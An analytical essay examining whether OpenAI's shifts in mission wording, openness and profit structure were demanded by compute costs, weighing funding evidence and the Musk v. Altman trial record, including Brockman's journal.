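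OpenAI published this exchange to show that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing AGI, and it does show that. It is good evidence against the theory that money gradually corrupted an unconditional commitment to openness, since the people in charge never had one. The certificate also qualified the commitment with the words "when applicable". But months after the founders had discussed becoming less open later, OpenAI told the authority that would grant its tax exemption that sharing was central to its mission, without saying "when applicable". Outsiders who relied on the public statements had no way to know that the policy was meant to be temporary.

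Both safety and commerce could explain what OpenAI did next. In 2019 it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, for fear of misuse. It released the weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run a model independently, later that year. Altman now calls that fear a "misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing AI in stages so that society can adjust. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, OpenAI offered its main language models as a service and kept their weights secret. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size and details of its training, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever's email had given only safety as a reason for becoming less open. The danger of misuse could justify keeping a model's weights secret, but it is a less obvious reason to stop sharing "plans", which the original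 promise also covered.

OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it released two models under the name gpt-oss that anyone can download, run and modify. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It did not release their training data, and its most capable models have remained closed. The release shows that OpenAI can still share useful technology when it judges the risk acceptable, but this is narrower than its 2016 promise to share research and software as a matter of course.

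Altman now describes sharing mainly as access. He wants to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and Desmarais reports that Altman compared AGI in a blog post to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold alone. Wide access serves that aim to a degree, and for most people a free chatbot is more useful than a file of weights. But people who use AI as a service depend on the provider, which sets the price, decides what the model will refuse to do and can close their accounts. The founders had worried about Google having this kind of control. Open weights reduce it, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are released.

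### Changes of end and changes of means

Some of the altered phrases described what OpenAI was for, and others described how it would get there or what would keep it honest.

| Phrase | What OpenAI did with it | End or means? |
|---|---|---|
| "advance digital intelligence" | Gave way to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | End, stated as a result and no longer as an activity |
| "help the world build safe AI technology" | Became developing and deploying it itself, in the return for 2021 | Means |
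| "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" | Made this the mission for 2021 to 2023, then dropped it | Means, described as an end |
| "safely" | Added for 2022, dropped for 2024 | A condition on the end, which the present sentence arguably implies |
| "openly share our plans and capabilities" | Dropped for 2018 | Means in the founders' emails, part of the end in the tax filings |
| "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Dropped for 2024 | A safeguard on the choice of means |
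| "widely and evenly distributed" | Dropped for 2024 | End |

The third row has received too little attention. Brockman said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for humanity, and the Charter also reads that way. But from 2021 to 2023, OpenAI told the tax authority that its mission was to build the technology. OpenAI can pursue a good outcome by helping another lab or slowing down, but a mission to build AGI requires it to keep competing. At least on paper, this resembles the goal displacement that Michels described. The 2024 return was an improvement by the same standard because it put the outcome first again.

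OpenAI still does not always distinguish between the two wordings. Its May 2025 letter gives the mission on the first page as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity", and later as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". The letter also attributes the first version to the founders in 2015, but cites the Charter, which dates from 2018. Neither the certificate nor the goal in the launch post mentions AGI. The founders may well have had AGI in mind, but OpenAI adopted the wording attributed to them more than two years later.

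The last row shows the clearest change in the goal itself. OpenAI still promises to benefit "all of humanity", but it has dropped the word "evenly", which was a promise about how the benefits would be shared. If AGI made everyone slightly better off and a few thousand shareholders immensely rich, OpenAI could claim to have fulfilled its present mission, but it could hardly claim to have spread the benefits as evenly as possible. The old phrase was never in the 2015 certificate's statement of the nonprofit's purpose, so OpenAI broke no duty under that text by deleting it. Altman's new principles go partway towards the old promise, since he wants prosperity to be "widely shared" and everyone to be able to have an excellent life, but both aims are compatible with very unequal shares. OpenAI says it changed its words to serve "the same goal", but it describes that goal as benefiting humanity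 and doesn't address how the benefits are distributed.

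## Did building AGI require more money than a nonprofit could raise?

OpenAI's main defence of its commercial turn is that it could not have achieved its mission on donations. If so, taking investors' money was a change of means that the original purpose demanded. The argument has four premises:

1. To make AGI benefit everyone, OpenAI has to work at the frontier, among the labs with the most capable models.
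2. Working at the frontier takes enormous amounts of compute, and the cost keeps rising.
3. Donors will not pay that much.
4. Investors will, if they can earn a return.

The argument also assumes that no other source of money would do, and that investors' terms leave the mission intact.

The claim about the frontier comes from OpenAI's Charter, which says the company must be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Critics reply that a smaller lab could have done valuable work without frontier models. The other three premises concern money, and there is a good deal of evidence on them.

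### What the founders expected AGI to cost

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters were worth having but that they "play a less important role" than the ideas of top researchers.

By June 2017, Sutskever had changed his mind about how much a big cluster mattered. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and researchers elsewhere had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment. Until then, a big cluster had only let a lab run more experiments at once, an advantage Sutskever considered so minor that a university lab could keep up with Google. Now a big cluster could run one experiment 100 times larger in about the same time, and he estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times. A discovery like this can justify a change of method, and Sutskever reported it before the founders began negotiating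 over a for-profit company.

A month later he gave figures in another of the emails that OpenAI published. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors (GPUs) to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially, but he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

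In the same email, Sutskever forecast that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for four to five years. Actual progress seems to have been much slower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate that GPUs deliver about 38% more computing power per dollar each year. Four years of tenfold gains would make hardware 10,000 times faster, whereas four years at 38% would increase computing power per dollar less than fourfold. Speed and value for money are different measures, and the estimate leaves out some gains from simpler arithmetic, but the gap still helps explain why $10 billion turned out to be too low.

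OpenAI's immediate needs were modest. In private notes from 6 November 2017, reproduced in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman put the upper bound for 2018 at $150 million and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth, though he may have been counting on investors he was already courting. Nine days later Musk wrote, "Even raising several hundred million won't be enough ..."

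In its 2024 account of the dispute, OpenAI simplifies this history by saying that the founders realised in 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". Sutskever estimated at the time that they would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total, and the phrase "billions per year" in the published emails is Musk's, from the end of 2018. Musk was not a neutral judge, since he had wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla and had left to pursue AI there. When OpenAI set up the capped-profit company in March 2019, it was preparing for costs that it expected to rise steeply, and was probably not about to run out of money.

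### What the frontier has cost since

Training costs rose steeply, although estimates vary with what they include. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, counting only energy and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, using data from the research group Epoch AI, estimated the cost of renting hardware at about $78 million for GPT-4 and $4 million for GPT-3.

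More recent training runs have cost several times as much. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. According to Poleg, who tracks Epoch's database, the most expensive known run as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

OpenAI's total spending on compute has grown faster than the cost of its individual models.

| Year | What the money bought | Approximate cost |
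|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI's compute for the year | $30 million |
| 2020 | Final training run of GPT-3, at rental prices | $4 million |
| 2023 | Final training run of GPT-4, at rental prices | $78 million |
| 2024 | OpenAI's compute for the year | $7 billion |
| 2025 | Final training run of Grok 4 | $490 million |
| 2025 | OpenAI's compute for the year | $17 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's compute for the year, as forecast in May | $50 billion |

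The first and last rows come from Brockman's testimony at the Musk trial, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Spending grew about 1,670-fold in nine years, from $30 million to $50 billion. That is an average of about 2.3 times a year, or a doubling roughly every ten months. Growth has recently been faster, at about three times a year according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

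OpenAI's forecasts have risen too. In September 2025 it expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the forecast for the total by 2030 rose from about $600 billion, which OpenAI gave investors in February 2026, to $750 billion by July. A presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal put it at about $856 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) cautions that this last figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a different definition.

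OpenAI would need to raise only part of the $856 billion from investors, because sales would cover some of the bill and partners would finance much of the construction. The same presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and a total cash shortfall of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Some of the spending is also uncertain. The brokerage Bernstein estimated in November that the compute contracts OpenAI has disclosed would cost $614 billion by 2030 if everything went to plan (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). Bernstein noted that delays and cancellations could reduce the sum.

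These numbers are what OpenAI plans to spend to stay among the leaders, which depends on its rivals. Nobody knows what AGI itself would cost. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is therefore not unusual for a frontier lab. But OpenAI has helped advance the frontier, so the cost of staying there is partly a result of its own choices.

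### Research or customers?

A critic could object that much of this money has little to do with building AGI. OpenAI runs its models for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom pay nothing, and a research lab without a chatbot would not have that expense.

OpenAI's audited accounts give a fairly clear answer. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published the main figures:

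| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the products) | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Administration | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

In 2025 OpenAI spent $13.23 billion running and marketing its products, almost exactly what it earned from them. The same was true in 2024. In effect, product revenue covered these costs and investors funded the research. Some of the research budget must have gone towards improving products rather than AGI, but dropping ChatGPT would still have saved investors very little.

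This answers the objection, but it also complicates the argument from OpenAI and its defenders that revenue pays for compute and compute leads to AGI. In these two years, revenue paid for almost no research. Fast-growing sales helped indirectly by persuading investors to provide the money.

Compute spending divides in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users. In 2025, according to Zitron, it paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for serving customers. The share spent on serving customers seems to have risen from about a quarter to more than a third, but the comparison is rough because Microsoft was not OpenAI's only supplier by then.

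Most of the money a frontier lab spends on research pays for finding out what works rather than for final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

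### What DeepSeek did and did not show

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling. DeepSeek had apparently trained its model for less than $6 million, an amount OpenAI could have covered with donations in 2018. Many commentators concluded from this figure that frontier AI was cheap.

The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of GPU time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek said in the report that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek owned its chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

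A fair comparison is with the $78 million it would have cost to rent the hardware for GPT-4's final training run. By that measure, DeepSeek trained a better model less than two years later for about a fourteenth of the price. This was impressive, but it fits a general pattern in which a given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach while the frontier becomes more expensive.

Later evidence from two other Chinese companies is more useful because they disclosed their research spending when they went public. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over roughly a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. A lab behind the frontier can skip many failed experiments by reading what others publish or training its models on the output of better ones. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from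 its model Claude for such training. Denain and Wu think their three companies are too few to show how much copying saves, but the difference in total spending is very large.

DeepSeek therefore shows that a serious AI lab doesn't need billions of dollars, but not that a lab can lead at the frontier without them. Following the frontier costs $141–216 million a year, close to the $150 million that Brockman thought OpenAI needed for 2018. But followers depend on another lab to go first, and it is unclear whether a follower could have served OpenAI's mission.

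DeepSeek's funding is also awkward for OpenAI. When DeepSeek released R1, it had not raised money from outside investors. Its only backer was High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder also ran, and the fund's profits had paid for a lab that came close to the frontier.

### Would donors have paid?

OpenAI received much less money than it had announced. Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) quotes Musk asking for a larger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". The founders then announced $1 billion in commitments, and Musk promised to cover whatever others did not give. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit has received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly $135 million in total. Musk testified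 that he gave $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. At its 2026 rate, OpenAI spends $137 million on compute every day, about as much as the nonprofit has received in total.

Relying on donors also gave one of them a lot of power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped during talks about OpenAI's future. The investor Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs. The concern that investors threaten the mission can also apply to donors, since they can make demands too.

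OpenAI may not have exhausted the supply of donations. According to Brockman's notes of November 2017, Musk complained that Bill Gates "didn't even stop by office" and predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard $10 billion. Musk also said that he had supplied 70% of the cash so far. If so, all the other donors together had given less than $20 million by then, and over $70 million of their money arrived later. Some of this was probably instalments on existing pledges, such as the $30 million over three years that the foundation Open Philanthropy had promised in 2017, but donors had not lost interest.

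OpenAI says that it tried fundraising as a nonprofit "for a time" after that meeting. In late January 2018, Brockman told Musk that there was "appetite for donations" among the people he had spoken to, and "very large appetite for investments". This is probably the best evidence of what donors would do, because Brockman wrote it at the time and to someone who knew many of the same people, but it is based on less than three months of conversations. In the same email, Brockman urged OpenAI to "try our best to remain a non-profit", so he evidently did not yet think it was hopeless.

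A large foundation could have provided Sutskever's $10 billion over a decade, though it would have been a large commitment. The Gates Foundation had an endowment of about $50 billion in 2017 and gave away nearly $5 billion that year. Several individual billionaires could also have afforded it. The usual reply is that no foundation or billionaire offered, and there is little reason to think any would have. In 2017 AGI seemed remote to most people, and OpenAI had few results to show beyond beating some Dota players.

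A better reply is that $10 billion would not have been enough. OpenAI's total costs for 2024 and 2025 came to more than $46 billion, nearly as much as the Gates Foundation's entire endowment in 2017. No charity has ever given one organisation that much money.

Donations could plausibly have paid for frontier research for several years after 2019, but they could hardly have kept OpenAI at the frontier in 2025. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final training run. For GPT-4, that suggests roughly $50–160 million in compute, excluding staff and assuming that someone else owned the hardware. If Musk had kept his promise to make up the $1 billion, OpenAI might have reached GPT-4 as a charity.

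Governments were another possible source of money. Sutskever compared AI to physics, where progress depends on the size of the particle accelerator, and taxpayers usually pay for those. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and finally to a "government project", with the date left as two question marks. The emails OpenAI has published contain no sign that anyone pursued the government project. Public money might well have been slow and come with military conditions, but this alternative deserves more attention than it has received.

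### The case for raising capital in 2019

The argument from necessity is fairly convincing for the original capped-profit company. By 2019 OpenAI had good technical reasons to expect costs to grow exponentially. It had made some effort to raise donations and had considered selling a digital currency to raise $10 billion, an idea it and Musk both dropped. It had no product to sell and little to borrow against.

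Investors were willing to accept a limit on their returns. Microsoft has invested $13 billion since 2019, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. Big technology companies can also profit from a lab by selling it services. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for services, more than Microsoft's total investment in it. These payments are revenue, not profit, but they show why a cloud company might back OpenAI even if its returns as a shareholder were limited.

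"Necessary" is still slightly too strong. Altman's email suggests that OpenAI could have waited a year or two and kept looking for donors. But waiting was risky if the founders were right about Google, and the structure they chose kept the nonprofit in charge and gave it all returns above the caps. The choice was reasonable on the evidence they had, and the growth in costs since then has largely vindicated it. Personal interest may also have played a part, but that does not change how much money OpenAI needed or how much a nonprofit could raise.

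### The case for removing the caps in 2025

Justifying the 2025 restructuring requires a separate argument, that investors would not put in enough money unless OpenAI removed the limit on their returns. OpenAI already had investors by then, so the argument that donors would not pay no longer applies.

The terms of OpenAI's funding rounds are evidence that it did. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and Reuters reported that investors could ask for their money back if the company failed to restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares and less complexity. In April 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank led a $40 billion round. Chan Loui said OpenAI might have to return $20 billion of it, but according to SoftBank's announcement, the round would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end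 of the year.

According to SoftBank, investors were prepared to put $20 billion into OpenAI even if the restructuring failed. This would have covered most of its $20.92 billion operating loss for 2025. OpenAI could have survived the year without removing the caps, but it needed to remove them to get the other $20 billion and to spend as much as it planned in 2026, when its compute budget roughly tripled, according to Epoch AI.

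The argument that OpenAI needed more money than a nonprofit could raise risks being circular. OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030 rose from at least $150 billion shortly before the restructuring to $600 billion a few months after it. Competition may have forced the increase, and the $600 billion forecast, made in February, was lower than the $1.4 trillion over eight years that Altman had mentioned in the autumn. But a company with easier access to capital also tends to make bigger plans. The size of those plans doesn't prove that the company needed the capital, unless the company can show that a smaller budget would have failed the mission. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not tried to do so.

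Investors' conditions are also the result of negotiation. SoftBank preferred unlimited returns, and OpenAI's leaders had little reason to resist a demand that suited them too. A higher cap might have satisfied the investors. The April 2025 round valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so a cap of ten times their money would not have reduced the new investors' returns until the company was worth about $3 trillion (ignoring any new shares issued), more than twice its valuation in November 2026. Such a cap would have been complicated and might have made a stock-market listing harder, but it would have preserved the nonprofit's claim on the extreme profits that had worried the founders.

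Altman said OpenAI was dropping the caps because the field now had many strong companies. That may be a good reason, but it is not a claim that OpenAI couldn't have raised the money with the caps in place.

OpenAI also claimed that the nonprofit's control had to end. Its December 2024 plan would have ended it, but OpenAI dropped that part after the attorneys general intervened. SoftBank still completed its investment, and in early 2026 investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put in another $122 billion. They were evidently willing to accept a charity in control. Nobody pressed them in the same way on the caps, so it is unknown whether they would have accepted those too.

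## Were the founders' choices driven by the mission or by personal interest?

OpenAI had good reasons to look for more money than donors would give, but the people who chose how to raise it could also expect to become rich or powerful. Elon Musk built his lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, around this conflict. The case, which went to trial in April and May 2026, made emails, sworn testimony and a private journal public. Two of the founders admitted that money influenced them in 2017, but they also risked losing their largest donor to keep one man from controlling AGI.

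### A verdict on timing

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. The jury in Oakland, California, heard two main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit* that, for the first claim, Musk had to show that his dealings with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had created a charitable trust, meaning a legal duty to use his gifts for a charitable purpose, and that the two men had violated it. Unjust enrichment means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

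Musk argued that Altman and Brockman took the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a business worth $800 billion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that "you can't steal a charity", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men from their posts and send any damages to the nonprofit. His expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

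OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with no conditions, as The Decoder (2026) reported. They said nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By their account, Musk demanded control, stopped paying when the other founders refused, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI.

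On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He argued that the breach was complete, or that he learned of it, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, which he said removed the profit caps. (According to OpenAI's announcements, the caps were removed in the 2025 restructuring.) OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

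The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Each side then claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it".

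The judge's earlier decisions do not settle the question. In March 2025 she refused to block the restructuring because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, as Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 she declined to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Such a ruling means that a case has factual disputes worth trying, but it is little evidence of who is right.

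Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the result would set a precedent "to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, since the timing was a question of fact and a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Even a successful appeal would probably concern the time limit and leave the question of betrayal for another trial.

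A trial on the merits might not have settled that question either. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, quotes Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, as saying that donors who dislike what a charity does can generally only stop giving. The exception is fraud, where someone lied to obtain the gift, which is why so much of the trial concerned what the founders had told Musk in 2017. Whether OpenAI misled Musk is a separate question from whether it drifted from its mission.

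### The fight for control in 2017

By the summer of 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form for OpenAI. They then spent about six weeks negotiating over who would own and run a for-profit company.

Musk asked for most of the shares and wanted to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, told Brockman in a message that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%. In mid-September he proposed to appoint four directors, against three for the other founders, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI's summary of the email ends the quotation there, but Musk added in the same sentence that "this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to about 16 people and to have a quarter of the influence on it.

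Musk was therefore not defending a pure nonprofit. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation on his behalf as OpenAI's proposed new home. According to notes of a call that month, Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit" to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a company, though he also said the nonprofit should continue "in some form". OpenAI pointed out in January 2026 that his court filing quoted only the part about a philanthropic endeavor. OpenAI also says that Musk told the others he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Earlier in 2017, it says, he had its researchers help fix Tesla's self-driving software and then hired one of them.

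On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They objected that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had said he intended to give up control later, but this did not reassure them. They offered to give up their equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if that would let them work with Musk.

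This is good evidence that they cared about the mission, because they wrote it privately to Musk, whose money they needed, years before anyone sued. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up.

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that during the negotiation they had allowed the idea of a financial return two or three years away "to drive our decisions". They had not pressed Musk over control because they thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?" So the prospect of wealth had brought them close to accepting terms that they themselves judged dangerous for the world. They realised this and changed course before signing, but it took them some weeks, and they credited Altman with standing his ground while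 they were ready to ignore the problem.

They were less complimentary about Altman's motives, telling him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how AGI connected to his political goals. In the emails OpenAI has published, Altman's only reply is that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The doubts of two close colleagues do not prove much, especially during a tense negotiation, but are a reminder that personal interest includes status and power, which a founder can pursue without owning shares.

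### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained the journal that Brockman kept during these years. In the entry that attracted the most attention, he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also described the moment as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

Brockman testified that the founders could either accept Musk's terms or refuse them, let Musk leave and build their own company. The Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports that he told the jury he would "feel I'm good" if he could reach a billion dollars, and would not then care which path they took. He rejected Molo's suggestion that he had been thinking about his own fortune instead of funding the nonprofit.

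His explanation is plausible, but money was still a factor, since by his own account he was comparing the two paths partly by whether each would make him a billionaire. The entry also shows that he was thinking about who would be in charge, which fits his email to Musk. Both concerns favoured refusing Musk's terms, so the entry cannot show which mattered more to him.

Reporters disagree about when Brockman wrote the entry, and the timing affects how bad it looks. Roytburg dates it to September 2017. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would make it more damaging. Sherwood News dates it to August 2018, which is presumably a mistake because Musk had left the board six months earlier and there were no terms left to accept.

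Brockman wrote several entries about honesty on 6 November 2017, after the talks had collapsed. According to OpenAI, Musk had asked him and Sutskever in October to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving Musk two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and signing a non-solicit agreement, which typically bars people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues. They were still considering this offer when Brockman wrote the entries. He used "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a public purpose.

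| What Brockman wrote | What the surrounding text adds | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "it was a lie" | He goes on to draft a more guarded statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see what they could raise | A few lines later he writes that "the true answer is that we want him out" |
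| Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" | He was imagining a fight that had not yet happened | Why he wrote "correctly" |
| It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him | He wrote this after a meeting with Musk that he thought had gone well | Whether it would have been acceptable to do so once Musk had left |

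The longer passages support OpenAI's reading of the first line. Musk's lawyers presented it as evidence that Brockman was hiding a plan, but he was trying to avoid making a promise he might break. OpenAI says that he and Sutskever turned down Musk's offer for this reason, and that "no one ever lied to Elon". It also says the two men had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a company. According to the notes, they "would have preferred the b-corp" but preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla, and Sutskever said he could be happy "in the non-profit world". In January 2018, Brockman was still urging Musk to help keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

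The line about not being honest is harder to explain by its context. Brockman expected Musk to accuse them one day of concealing their wish for a for-profit without him, and he thought the accusation would be correct. OpenAI does not address the word "correctly" in its commentary. It does acknowledge that the founders privately considered removing Musk from the board and decided against it because they thought trying to work with him was "the moral thing to do". OpenAI's January 2026 post does not mention the $1 billion entry.

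Later events partly rebut the charge of stealing the nonprofit. Musk resigned in February 2018 and, by OpenAI's account, told its staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions. In 2019 he received an advance copy of the announcement of the capped-profit company and asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. OpenAI says it offered him equity several times and that he declined. This is hard to describe as converting the charity behind his back. But Musk's approval in 2019 would not cover the removal of the profit caps six years later, since the caps were a large part of the plan he had read.

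The argument over who misled Musk also leaves out the people OpenAI was supposed to benefit. Brockman wrote about stealing the nonprofit "from him", but a charity does not belong to its largest donor. Even if Musk had agreed to everything, the public would still have had reason to ask whether the new structure served its interests.

The journal is an unusually candid source, but lawyers chose most of the public extracts. Musk's side picked the most damaging lines, and OpenAI published longer passages that helped its defence. Brockman also looks worse than his colleagues partly because he wrote his thoughts down. No comparable journal of Altman's or Musk's has become public, and there is no reason to assume either thought less about money or power.

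### What the founders stand to gain

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion. Newsday (2026) reported that he had not invested any of his own money. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time, so he owned about 3.5% of it. His stake was worth roughly 15% as much as the Foundation's, which was worth about $200 billion.

The Information reported that Musk's lawyers contrasted this fortune with OpenAI's founding documents, under which it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The clause does not rule out generous pay or pay in shares. It is harder to judge whether $30 billion is reasonable pay, because most of the value came from growth that nobody could have counted on when OpenAI set up the company.

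Molo asked several times why Brockman, who had been content with the idea of $1 billion, had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI through "blood, sweat and tears" after Musk left, and had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history. He denied that his stake breached his duty to humanity. The judge said he "hasn't really answered the question". Still, few people would give away 97% of their wealth if asked, and Brockman's refusal does not show that he ran OpenAI for the money.

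Brockman's stake is more relevant to the 2025 restructuring. The caps had covered employees too, so removing them also lifted a limit on what the company's leaders could earn. His shares may never have come near that limit, but he and others with large holdings had an interest in removing it.

Altman has repeatedly said that he owns no equity in OpenAI, so he did not gain in this way. His fortune, which Forbes puts at about $3.5 billion, comes from stakes in hundreds of other companies, including Reddit, the payments firm Stripe and the nuclear fusion start-up Helion. This creates a different conflict, because OpenAI's decisions can make those companies more valuable. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, according to *Republicans Investigate Sam Altman’s Personal Investments For Conflicts Of Interest* (2026). If OpenAI had led the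 round, money raised for its mission would have supported the price of Altman's own shares.

Two groups of officials took this up during the trial. On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing, all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and documents about the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' potential conflicts, including Altman's. The chairman, James Comer, wrote that the committee wanted to keep charitable funds from "artificially increasing the market value" of companies in which an executive had an interest, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*.

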